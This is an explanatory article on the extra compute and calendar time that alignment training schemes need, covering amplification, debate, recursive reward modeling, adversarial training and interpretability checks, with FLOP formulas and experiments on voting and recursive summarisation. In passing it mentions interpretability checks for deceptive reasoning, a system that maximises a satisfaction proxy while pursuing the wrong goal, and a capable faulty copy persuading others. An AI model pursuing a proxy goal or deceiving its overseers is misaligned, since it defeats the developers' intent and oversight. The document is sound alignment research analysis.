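# Compute and calendar-time costs of recursive, adversarial and multi-model training for AI alignment

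## What training overhead means and how to count it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Several of its best-known proposals change how developers train a model. In some, copies of the model help a person set its training targets, argue against each other or judge each other's work. In others, developers attack the model during training or inspect its internal computation as it learns. These changes take extra computation, calendar time or both. Training overhead is that extra amount, measured against a named baseline that trains a model of similar capability. A scheme's multiplier is its total computation or time divided by the baseline's.

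The size of the overhead matters because developers compete. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked of each proposal whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. He called this training competitiveness, as distinct from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had set a stricter standard. They wanted aligned training to carry no penalty in cost or performance, since any penalty gives someone a reason to build an unaligned system instead. An overhead multiplier of 1.5 fails that standard, but under Hubinger's it may be acceptable for a developer far ahead of its rivals and too much for one that is barely ahead. His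 test is therefore more forgiving but also harder to apply.

### How developers train a model

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. All later training is called post-training, which uses less computation but much more human labour.

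Some post-training continues the earlier training on carefully chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task (a rollout), the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can often score a mathematics problem by checking the answer. Vaguer tasks need human judgment, but people cannot read every attempt, so developers train a reward model to predict human judgments and use it for most of the scoring. Most alignment schemes add their overhead to post-training, whose share of the total has been rising.

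### The schemes

Amplification starts with a question that is too hard for a person to answer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which the person splits the question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in a single pass, a step called distillation, and the improved model helps with the next round. The overhead comes mainly from running several copies to make each training target.

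In debate, two copies of a model receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner, which receives the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. After training, developers can drop the debate and use only the opening answer, so debate adds overhead to training but not to later use.

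In recursive reward modeling, a person trains an agent using a reward model, then uses that agent to help evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and repeats the process for still harder tasks. For example, a person judging a machine-written novel might rely on agents that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Each step needs its own feedback and training, although Leike and colleagues noted that the agents could share parameters or even be copies of one model.

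Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make the current model fail and then training on them. The search adds most of the overhead because developers must repeat it as the model changes. Hubinger also discusses a "relaxed" form in which a human overseer, with help from the model, estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically, and training lowers that estimate.

Developers can use interpretability checks to look inside a model for signs of deception or other unwanted reasoning. They can run these checks at intervals or feed the results into training throughout. Hubinger credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with comparing such a check to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf, because developers throw the model away and start again if something looks wrong. The inspection may take little compute, but starting again requires another training run.

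### Counting computation

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through a network, called a forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (parameters are the numbers a model learns), because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, as the appendix to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

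Learning requires a backward pass as well, which works out how each parameter should change. The derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, splits this into two equal parts. Sending the error signal back through a layer costs 2 FLOP per parameter, and finding the change to that layer's own parameters costs another 2. With the forward pass, the total comes to 6. For a model with N parameters and T tokens:

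- forward passes only: about 2 × N × T FLOP
- training: about 6 × N × T FLOP

Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Running the same tokens through the model without training it would use 2 × 10²² FLOP. The rule also applies to reinforcement learning, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses it to add up the compute used in each training step.

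So one training step costs about as much as three forward passes. This is a handy exchange rate, since forward passes make up much of what alignment schemes add: copies answer subquestions, debaters write statements, judges read them. Suppose a scheme adds m forward passes by a model of the same size for every training step, each over the same number of tokens. Its multiplier is then

1 + m/3.

Three extra forward passes double the compute of a training step. A judge model with a tenth of the parameters that processes everything once adds about 3 percent.

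The figures of 2 and 6 are approximations. They leave out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the counting rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes behind a large database of AI models, include only the active ones. The ratio of backward to forward compute also varies. Epoch AI puts it at 2 to 1 for most layers when the model processes many examples at once, but at 3 to 1 when it processes few. At 3 to 1, a training step equals four forward passes, so each extra forward pass adds a quarter of the baseline compute instead of a third.

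These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about what companies actually spend. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error in either direction even in its most confident training estimates. An outsider could not tell from such an estimate whether a developer had used a scheme with a multiplier of 2.

### Four shapes of overhead

The overhead multiplier for one task is little help in estimating the overhead for harder tasks unless one also knows how it grows with difficulty. For schemes that break problems into parts, the natural measure of difficulty is recursion depth, the number of levels of subquestions between a task and questions that someone can answer directly. The table uses invented numbers to show four patterns of growth, with the multiplier at three depths.

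| Shape | Example | Depth 1 | Depth 5 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off addition | Training a single judge for 5% of the baseline cost | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Fixed multiplier | Three extra forward passes per training step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growth in proportion to depth | Each level adds half the baseline cost | 1.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Exponential growth | Each level doubles the cost | 2 | 32 | 1,048,576 |

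The one-off addition and the fixed multiplier are both constant-factor overheads, meaning that the ratio of total to baseline compute stays below some bound however deep the recursion goes. They differ when the baseline grows. If it becomes ten times larger and the same judge still suffices, the judge adds 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, while three extra forward passes per step still double the compute.

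At depth 1, the exponential scheme has exactly the same overhead as the one with the fixed multiplier, and the scheme whose overhead grows in proportion to depth appears to have less than either. Determining which pattern applies requires measurements at several depths, or an argument about the mechanism, because the patterns can't be distinguished by testing only shallow problems.

It is easy to make computation grow exponentially by accident. If every question splits into two, a scheme that answers each one afresh has more than a million questions to answer after twenty levels of splitting. Irving and colleagues illustrate how debate can avoid this with the task of counting the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ. Checking every number directly takes 2ⁿ checks. In a debate, one side states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must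 also be false, and the opponent names that half. The two sides then divide it again, and after about n rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can check. For n = 40, that is about 40 rounds instead of about 1.1 trillion checks.

That comparison covers only the length of one debate between perfect players. The example puts no bound on how much training players need before they reliably find the false half. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach the theoretical limit.

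### The choice of baseline

The same scheme can look expensive or free depending on what it replaces. Imagine one that spends nine forward passes making each training target and then takes one training step on it, for a total of twelve forward passes' worth of computation. (All passes cover the same number of tokens.)

If correct answers are already available, ordinary supervised learning needs only the training step, which takes as much compute as three forward passes, and the scheme's multiplier is 4. Christiano and colleagues used this demanding comparison when they tested amplification on small algorithmic puzzles.

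Next, suppose there are no ready answers but a program can score attempts, as in a board game. Reinforcement learning has to generate each attempt before training on it, which brings the compute to four forward passes' worth and lowers the multiplier to 3. Models also tend to learn less from each example this way. If reinforcement learning needed three times as many attempts to reach the same skill, it would also use twelve forward passes' worth of compute, and the multiplier would be 1.

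For some tasks neither baseline exists. Christiano and colleagues call these "beyond human scale" and give the example of designing a transit system, which no program can score and no single person can judge well. If only amplification could train a model for such work, its overhead could not be expressed as a ratio. Hubinger makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, which may take far more resources than plain language modelling. He argues that the difference doesn't matter if no less demanding method can produce powerful systems.

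This argument is weaker than it looks, because a rival who lacks a good training signal can use a bad one. Christiano and colleagues point out that people often settle for a short-term proxy, and they describe a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. Such a system might be capable and profitable while pursuing the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning on a proxy is therefore usually the relevant baseline for training competitiveness, even when no other method can train the intended task properly. The "no alternative" baseline is still useful for judging whether a scheme is worth the compute and time it takes to someone who needs the task done well.

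### Computation and elapsed time

A FLOP count does not show how long a training run takes. Epoch AI also estimates computation from hardware and training time, multiplying the number of chips by the days they run, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the fraction of that speed they actually achieve. Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 chip-days to train. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total would be the same for 25 chips running for 100 days or 250 chips running for 10, as long as utilization stayed the same. Utilization in large training runs is typically between 30 and 50 percent because chips wait for memory and for data from other chips, so adding chips does not always shorten a run proportionally.

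A scheme with a multiplier of 2 can turn a 100-day run into a 200-day run on the same chips, or keep it at about 100 days on twice as many. Christiano and colleagues took the second approach, generating training targets on a parallel worker while the model trained. But a developer whose chips are all in use has to take the extra ones from another project, which delays that project.

More chips save time only on work that can run in parallel. An assistant cannot help evaluate its successor until it is good enough to be useful, and people take time to read transcripts. If a developer trains in ten rounds and holds a three-day human review after each, the reviews add thirty days to the schedule regardless of how many chips the developer owns, but they add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

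## Why distillation can hold amplification to a fixed multiple

Amplification looks like the scheme most likely to need exponentially many model calls. If each question splits into five subquestions and the splitting continues for six levels, the full tree holds 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 questions. A developer who worked through the whole tree to make one training target would need that many model calls, and a seventh level would raise the number to 97,656.

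Distillation avoids this because the model learns the lower levels first. By the time it reaches the top question, the current model can already answer each of the five subquestions in a single call, and a sixth call combines the answers. Each target therefore takes 6 calls instead of 19,531, and would still take 6 if the tree had seven levels.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person might split this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact. The smallest subtasks are ones such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The model learns these from people, then learns slightly larger tasks from answers that a person assembles with its help. When someone later asks about the whole network, the model can answer the question about the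 servers without going back to individual log lines.

### The premises

The argument that this keeps the overhead constant has four premises:

1. A person, or a model of that person, can answer each training question by asking a limited number of subquestions and combining the answers.
2. When a question comes up in training, the current model can already answer its subquestions well enough to help.
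3. The model can learn to give the combined answer in one pass.
4. The baseline has to train on much the same range of questions, so amplification needs at most a fixed multiple of its training steps.

If all four premises hold, making a target for a deep question takes no more compute than making one for a shallow question, and the multiplier does not depend on depth. The work on the easier questions is still necessary, and it drops out of the comparison only because the baseline includes it too. This makes the fourth premise easy to overlook.

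The saving resembles that of dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and stores the answers in a table for use in solving larger ones. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as an analogue in which a neural network replaces the table. Unlike a table, the network can also answer questions it wasn't trained on, though its answers may be wrong.

Game-playing systems had already used the same loop. In expert iteration, a search algorithm uses a network's suggestions to find better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict the results of the search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero work in a very similar way. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, describes AlphaGo Zero's search as the amplification step and training the network to imitate that search as the distillation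 step. No search could cover every possible game of Go, but each round needs only a limited search because the network has already learned from the results of earlier searches.

Methods of this kind reached strong play in Hex, Go, chess and shogi, which is good evidence that many rounds of amplification and distillation can build on each other. However, the rules of a game determine who has won, so the search can be corrected against an outside standard. Amplification has no such standard, and what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the results.

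### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without an outside standard, using five puzzles about permutations, functions and graphs. A hand-written program, the decomposer, replaced the human expert.

| Puzzle | What the model had to find | How the decomposer split the question | Queries to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k repeats of a shuffle | Follow about half the repeats, then the rest from there | 7,000 |
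| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Evaluate the two variables in the definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group that contains an item | Find an item closer to the label, then ask for that item's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
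| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Set the first open position to 0 and then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Wildcard search is the clearest example of the saving. A pattern with six open positions produces a full tree of 127 questions, 64 of which are lookups of a single value. Amplification requires answering only the two questions directly below the top one.

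A real person could not decompose millions of questions, so the researchers trained a second network, the predictor, to predict the decomposer's decisions. Four processes ran in parallel. The first gave the decomposer sample questions, had the main model answer the subquestions, and recorded the decomposer's decisions. The second trained the predictor on these records. The third used the predictor and the main model to make new question-and-answer pairs, and the fourth trained the main model on those pairs. The puzzles grew from 8 elements to 64, getting harder whenever the model reached 85 percent accuracy.

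Compared with supervised learning on the correct answers, amplification learned all five puzzles with what Christiano and colleagues call "at worst a modest slowdown". It needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but took the same elapsed time because the worker that made the targets ran in parallel. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning with less information rather than beating it, and by that standard the experiment succeeded.

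Amplification's largest reduction was in outside information. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the decomposer, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The predictor made the remaining decisions about how to split questions and combine answers, which were too many for any team of people to make. A run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches, each with 50 puzzles and, by the end, 64 or 128 questions per puzzle. With 150,000 batches and 64 questions per puzzle, the model would train on at most 480 million question-answer pairs. If it used each pair about ten times, there would be up to 48 million different targets, each requiring several of these decisions.

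Learning to imitate the decomposer took little training in the experiment, but that may not hold for real tasks. Splitting a permutation in half follows a simple rule, while predicting how an expert would break down a transit plan might require a high-quality language model, as the researchers acknowledge. They still expect learning to decompose a task to take less training than learning to solve it directly. That seems reasonable, but the experiment cannot confirm it because its decomposer was a short program.

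### A formula for the multiplier

The overhead per training step follows from four quantities:

- c, the number of model calls needed to make one target
- f, the cost of one call, counted as one forward pass
- r, the number of times the model trains on each target before discarding it
- t, the cost of one training step

Making a target costs c × f. Spread over r training steps, this adds c × f / r to each one. The baseline pays only t, so the multiplier is

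1 + (c × f) / (r × t).

If a training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, the multiplier becomes 1 + c / (3r), which does not include recursion depth. In the 2018 experiment, each target needed 3 to 10 calls to the main model and the same number to the predictor, or 6 to 20 in total, and the model trained on each target about ten times. The table gives the multiplier for these values and for some less favourable ones.

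| Calls per target | Each target used 10 times | Used 3 times | Used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 34.3 |
| 19,531 (the full tree) | 652 | 2,171 | 6,511 |

If amplification also needs more training steps than the baseline, the multiplier rises in proportion. A quarter more steps would raise it from 1.7 to about 2.1.

The formula gives 1.2 to 1.7 for the experiment, less than the "about twice" that Christiano and colleagues report. Their figure is based on time rather than a FLOP count. Making a target took about as long as all the training on it. Treating a call as equal to a training step gives a multiplier between 1.6 and 3, which roughly matches their result. Calls plausibly took longer than their FLOP count implies because the model produces an answer one symbol at a time and a later subquestion may depend on an earlier answer,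 so the hardware can do less work in parallel than during training.

The FLOP count also assumes that every call processes as much text as a training step. In the experiment, the predictor received only the questions and answers, not the whole puzzle, so its calls took less compute. The main model processed the whole puzzle, but only once. Reusing the result for every question about that puzzle made training about ten times faster.

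For a language model, sharing could matter even more. With a design document of 50,000 tokens and twenty subquestions that take 500 tokens each, including the answers, the model processes about 1 million tokens if every call rereads the document. It processes only 60,000, about a seventeenth as many, if all the calls share one reading. Without sharing, amplification might take far more compute than the number of calls suggests.

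A fixed multiple can also be large. A game-playing system that runs its network 300 times before each move and trains on each position once uses 101 times as much compute as a system that is given those moves, no matter how long the game lasts. AlphaZero's developers could accept a large multiple because no one had a supply of better moves to learn from. A developer of aligned AI has less freedom to accept one if rivals can train on a proxy that takes little compute.

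### Testing the premises

The number of calls stayed low in the 2018 experiments partly because the researchers fixed it in advance and chose puzzles that split neatly into parts. A comparison of two transit designs is harder to split. Christiano and colleagues sketch a breakdown that starts with usefulness, cost and possible risks, then divides usefulness into the needs of different groups of riders, likely demand and general reliability. The person can make fewer calls by asking only the broad questions and leaving the rest to the model, but has to ask more detailed questions if the model is not yet good at broad ones. The number of calls per target therefore depends partly on how well earlier rounds of distillation have gone.

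Training can make progress even if the split is inefficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, their answers are still worth imitating. This makes it more likely that amplification will work at all, but it weakens the case for a low overhead. Ten calls that yield a small improvement use as much compute as ten that yield a large one, and the model may need more rounds to reach the same skill.

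Reuse is the easiest quantity for a developer to change, and it has a large effect. At 20 calls per target, using each target five times instead of ten raises the multiplier from 1.7 to 2.3. More reuse would lower the multiplier, but targets go out of date, since the current model may already do better than the early model and helpers that made them. The model also tends to learn less from repeated examples than from new ones, so heavy reuse may require extra training steps, which would cancel some of the saving.

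This experiment gives less evidence about whether the model can learn the amplified answers. As OpenAI points out, each puzzle has a direct method of solution, which the researchers pretended not to know. Supervised learning on the correct answers also succeeded, so the network could clearly represent a solution. With a new scientific or political question, a developer would not know beforehand whether any model of affordable size could give, in one pass, the answer that a large tree of reasoning had produced. If none could, the developer would have to train a larger model or keep some of the decomposition in the finished system. Even on the puzzles, the model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and such errors can build up from level to level.

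The fourth premise held almost automatically in 2018. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion would also come up reasonably often, and supervised learning needed to start with small puzzles anyway. Outside such puzzles, amplification could require training on questions that supervised learning would not need. Someone who wants a model to assess transit plans might not otherwise train it to estimate how often buses break down, but amplification would require that skill if the person asks about it. Christiano and colleagues leave the choice of questions to the system's designer, and a poor choice would add training steps that the formula does not count.

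The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loop can run at a low multiple when the premises hold, but weak evidence that they hold for the tasks alignment researchers care about. It also did not measure the multiple separately at each depth, so the claim that the multiple is constant rests on how the method works and on one rough estimate for all five puzzles.

### Reinforcement learning as the baseline

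The multiplier is lower against reinforcement learning, which already pays to generate its own rollouts. If a rollout costs one forward pass and the model trains on it r times, the baseline costs 1 + 3r. Replacing the rollout with an amplified answer that takes c calls brings the cost to c + 3r, and the multiplier becomes

(c + 3r) / (1 + 3r).

When the model uses each target once, this gives a multiple of 2.25 with 6 calls and 5.75 with 20, compared with 3 and 7.7 when the baseline is supervised learning. When it uses each target ten times, changing the baseline makes little difference, because training takes more compute than generation in both cases.

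Reinforcement learning often generates several attempts at the same question in order to compare them. Generating eight attempts and training on each once takes as much compute as 32 forward passes. Making one amplified target with 20 calls and training on it once takes 23. If the model learned as much from that single target as from the eight attempts, amplification would use less compute, with a multiplier of about 0.7. The 2018 experiment did not test this, since its only baseline was supervised learning.

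Amplification can also supply the reward instead of the answer. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would work this way, with the model attempting a task and the amplified system helping to score the attempt. The developer then pays for the rollout, the training and the scoring. If the amplified system scores a fraction p of the rollouts, and each of its calls costs about as much as a rollout, the multiplier is

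1 + (p × c) / 4.

Scoring every rollout would give a multiple of 2.5 with 6 calls and 6 with 20 calls. Scoring only some rollouts can reduce this multiple. The model would then learn the rest of what it needs without a reward, for example by learning how its environment responds to its actions.

In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano described the goal as an overhead of about 10 percent. By the formula above, that would let the amplified system score one rollout in 15 if it makes 6 calls for each, or one in 50 if it makes 20. Christiano thought the overhead could be acceptable if scoring so few rollouts were enough and didn't take too much compute, but he called whether this is possible "a big open question".

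Kokotajlo rated the scheme less favourably, as reasonably quick to develop but weaker on cost and performance, though he presented this as a quick impression. He later said he had thought current versions were not competitive on cost, and Christiano replied that the best implementation at the time would be neither competitive nor aligned in a way that scales. The 10 percent is therefore a target for future research, and the "about twice" from the puzzles is the closest figure to a measurement.

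In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect the finished system to be competitive in use, because it is just another trained model. She calls the time and resources needed for training "a more open question" and says she has not explored what would have to be true for them to be competitive.

According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, training a language model to imitate abilities that another model gained through reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did. This supports the premise that a model can learn from another system's answers with a reasonable amount of compute. But the finding concerns copying a finished model, whose outputs stay useful throughout training. In amplification, the teacher improves along with the student, so the developer has to keep generating new targets.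 If the student needs only one training step per target instead of ten, total compute falls, but generating targets becomes a larger share of it, so the multiple over supervised learning rises.

The baseline may be moving towards amplification. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses developers using much more computation to run models during training. One possible result is self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model thinks at length and its successor learns to reach the same answers faster. A developer who trains this way to improve capability already runs many calls per target. If the ordinary method used 15 calls per target and a version with human-style decomposition used 20, with each target used once, the alignment scheme's multiplier would be 23/18,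 or about 1.3, even though both methods would use several times as much compute as supervised learning.

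## When cost grows with recursion depth and task difficulty

With distillation, each training target in the tree of 19,531 questions takes six model calls, but only if the method's assumptions hold. If one fails, the overhead may stay within a fixed bound or grow with every level of the tree.

### How errors build up

Suppose each call has a 1 percent chance of an error, independent of the other calls, and an error makes every answer that depends on it wrong. The model then gets 99 percent of the bottom questions right. One level up, each answer depends on six calls, and 94 percent are right. Over the next three levels, each answer depends on 31, 156 and 781 calls, and accuracy falls to 73 percent, 21 percent and 0.04 percent. The full tree contains about 195 errors.

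In real tasks, errors often do less damage because a person who combines the answers may notice a bad one. But errors can still build up through distillation, because the model learns from targets made with its own answers and can pass their mistakes on to the next level. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this on their puzzles, where the model always lagged slightly behind the system it imitated.

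The usual remedy is to ask every question several times and keep the majority answer. With five votes, the majority is wrong only if at least three votes are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 questions. The table gives the chance that at least one question in the tree still gets a wrong answer.

| Votes per question | Tree of 19,531 questions | One level deeper (97,656 questions) |
|---|---|---|
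| 3 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With five votes, the smaller tree has 0.19 wrong answers on average. Two more votes cut that number by a factor of about 29, while two more levels make the tree 25 times larger, so one extra vote per level is enough to keep the risk roughly constant. The number of votes therefore grows in proportion to depth, or equivalently with the logarithm of the number of questions.

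A fixed number of votes could be enough for amplified training, because the targets only need to be more accurate than the model learning from them. A single attempt at a target takes six calls and is wrong about 6 percent of the time. The majority of five attempts is wrong about 0.2 percent of the time, which is lower than the model's own 1 percent at every level. Five attempts take 30 calls, which raises the multiplier from 1.2 to 2 if the model trains on each target ten times, and from 3 to 11 if it trains on each target once.

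### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call gave the model the overall strategy and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

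The system kept asking each question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. This rule takes less compute than fixing the number of votes in advance because most questions need only three. In the tree of 19,531 questions with a 1 percent error rate per call, it would use about 3.1 calls per question and have a 2 percent chance of getting at least one question wrong, compared with 17.5 percent for five fixed votes.

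Meyerson and colleagues also derived that the lead in votes an answer needs rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total compute for s steps grows as s × ln s. The votes on a step can run in parallel, so elapsed time grows only in proportion to s.

The cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each call handles, because two votes agree only when their whole sequences match. At 99 percent accuracy per step, giving each call 100 steps would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 23,000. Asking a few broad subquestions instead of many narrow ones may save calls but require enough extra votes to outweigh the saving.

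*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle to a chain of 196 dependent tool calls, repeating single arithmetic operations to make them reliable. Both experiments used existing models without further training, on problems where every step has one correct answer and the method is known beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues began to address the need for a known method by having the model propose ways to split large multiplications and vote on the proposals. They describe the results as promising but preliminary.

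### Errors that copies share

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes. If all copies get the same 0.1 percent of questions wrong, about 20 answers in the tree of 19,531 will be wrong however many votes the developer collects. Voting can also make errors more likely. If each copy gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68 percent of the time and the majority of seven 71 percent.

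Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Distillation makes this worse, because a mistake the model learned at one level recurs every time someone asks the question.

The Hanoi experiment shows that even very uniform steps can have shared errors. In two test runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong in both. If errors had been independent in the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was considerably higher when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, and one step took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors. The model was wrong on about 1 in 1,000 short answers but about 1 in 10 answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, so length was a useful warning sign. Rewording the question for each vote might also help,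 though Meyerson and colleagues did not test this.

Errors also depend on each other when a model works through many steps in one long text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without room to reason before answering, even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Planting mistakes in the earlier turns led to more mistakes later, except in models that reasoned before answering. Hou and Zhou (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy on repeated operations falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. For every model and task they studied, they rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent.

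These findings favour amplification over a single long chain of reasoning, because each of its calls can start with a short, fresh text. In the Hanoi experiment, where every call started this way, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. But Sinha and colleagues also found that combining parallel answers did not match the gains from a larger model. If a developer needs a larger model rather than more votes to improve accuracy, the overhead could be far higher than the logarithmic formula suggests.

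### Reliability amplification

Majority voting requires matching answers, and two good transit plans will rarely be identical. Paul Christiano proposed a more general method called reliability amplification. Three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks one with the most votes. If each copy fails independently 1 percent of the time, at least two of the three fail about 0.03 percent of the time.

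The method reaches that figure only if two sound copies can always outvote a bad one, so they must be able to recognise a good answer. On a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, three sound copies may each give a different good answer, and if copies can't tell good answers from bad, discussion and voting leave the failure rate at 1 percent. The copies must also be about equally capable, since a much more capable bad copy could persuade the others. Finally, failures must be rare on every question, because sound copies will be in the minority on any question where the model nearly always fails.

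The compute needed depends heavily on how well copies judge each other. A target made from six calls fails about six times as often as one call. If each call fails 0.1 percent of the time and two sound copies always recognise each other's answers, one round with three copies brings the failure rate below that of a single call, using 18 calls per target. If a round only halves the failure rate, this takes three nested rounds, with 27 attempts and 162 calls. When the model trains on each target ten times, the compute multipliers are 1.6 and 6.4 respectively. These multipliers don't depend on recursion depth, but they exclude the discussion between copies, which also leaves each copy less capacity for the actual question. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that amplification would gain more ability than these rounds lose.

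Developers may need less redundancy when the amplified system supplies rewards instead of answers. An overseer that fails 1 percent of the time changes the average reward only slightly, so training still discourages very bad actions.

Evidence on whether models can find each other's mistakes is mixed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge individual steps in records of AI agents working on tasks with tools. On the longest quarter of these records, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points at judging steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points at locating the first error, though one model's scores held up fairly well when it reasoned before answering. Checking therefore becomes less reliable as the work gets longer. Debate faces the same difficulty with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to locate.

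### Training a model to summarise books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarise books recursively, a task with no simple right answer. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book, usually three levels above the passages.

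People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, looking only at the text the model had received. This saved human time, because reading and summarising a whole book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

Errors did build up. Summaries of whole books received clearly lower ratings than summaries at any single level. On average, the whole-book summaries were well below human quality, although more than 5 percent of the best model's scored 6 out of 7.

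As the model improved, its summaries changed, so the levels above received inputs unlike those they had trained on. More training on the passages generally produced better summaries one level up, but the researchers didn't measure how much of this extra training was necessary. If each new level requires another round on every level below it, six levels take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 rounds instead of 6, or 3.5 times as many. Twenty levels take 210 rounds instead of 20, or 10.5 times as many. Under this assumption, the multiplier grows in proportion to depth, and the rounds add elapsed time because each one depends on the last.

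The experiment is more encouraging about the range of subquestions, because training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them worked about as well as training on tasks from the whole tree. The model could apply the same skill at every level, so extra levels needed little or no separate training. But the similar results may partly reflect problems with training on the whole tree, since the last 175-billion-parameter model trained that way was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected poor inputs, noisy ratings and a bad mix of tasks, and could not rule out a bug or chance.

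Summarising is an unusually uniform task. If each level of a transit question needed as much training as the top level, the multiplier would grow in proportion to the number of levels. If each of the five subquestions under every question needed a separate skill, the multiplier would grow exponentially with the number of levels. Real subquestions probably overlap enough to avoid exponential growth, since estimating how many people will use a bus line helps with many plans.

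Wu and colleagues trained the model to summarise books in stages because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, far fewer than a book contains. To prepare one input for the top level, they had to run the model on everything below, which took about 220 calls for a typical book. They reduced this computation by generating the trees of summaries in advance and reusing them.

Skipping distillation in this way brings back exponential growth. In the five-way tree, a target takes 31 calls instead of 6 if the model can only answer questions two levels down, 156 at three levels and 781 at four. With each target used ten times, the multiplier rises from 1.2 to 2 at two levels, 6.2 at three and 27 at four. Any task whose answers are too complex for the model to learn in one pass would have this problem, even if every call were accurate.

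### Tasks that do not split easily

Some information only makes sense in context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Small details can also add up to an important theme even though none is important enough to include in a chapter summary. More votes would not help in either case, because every copy of the model gets the same incomplete text.

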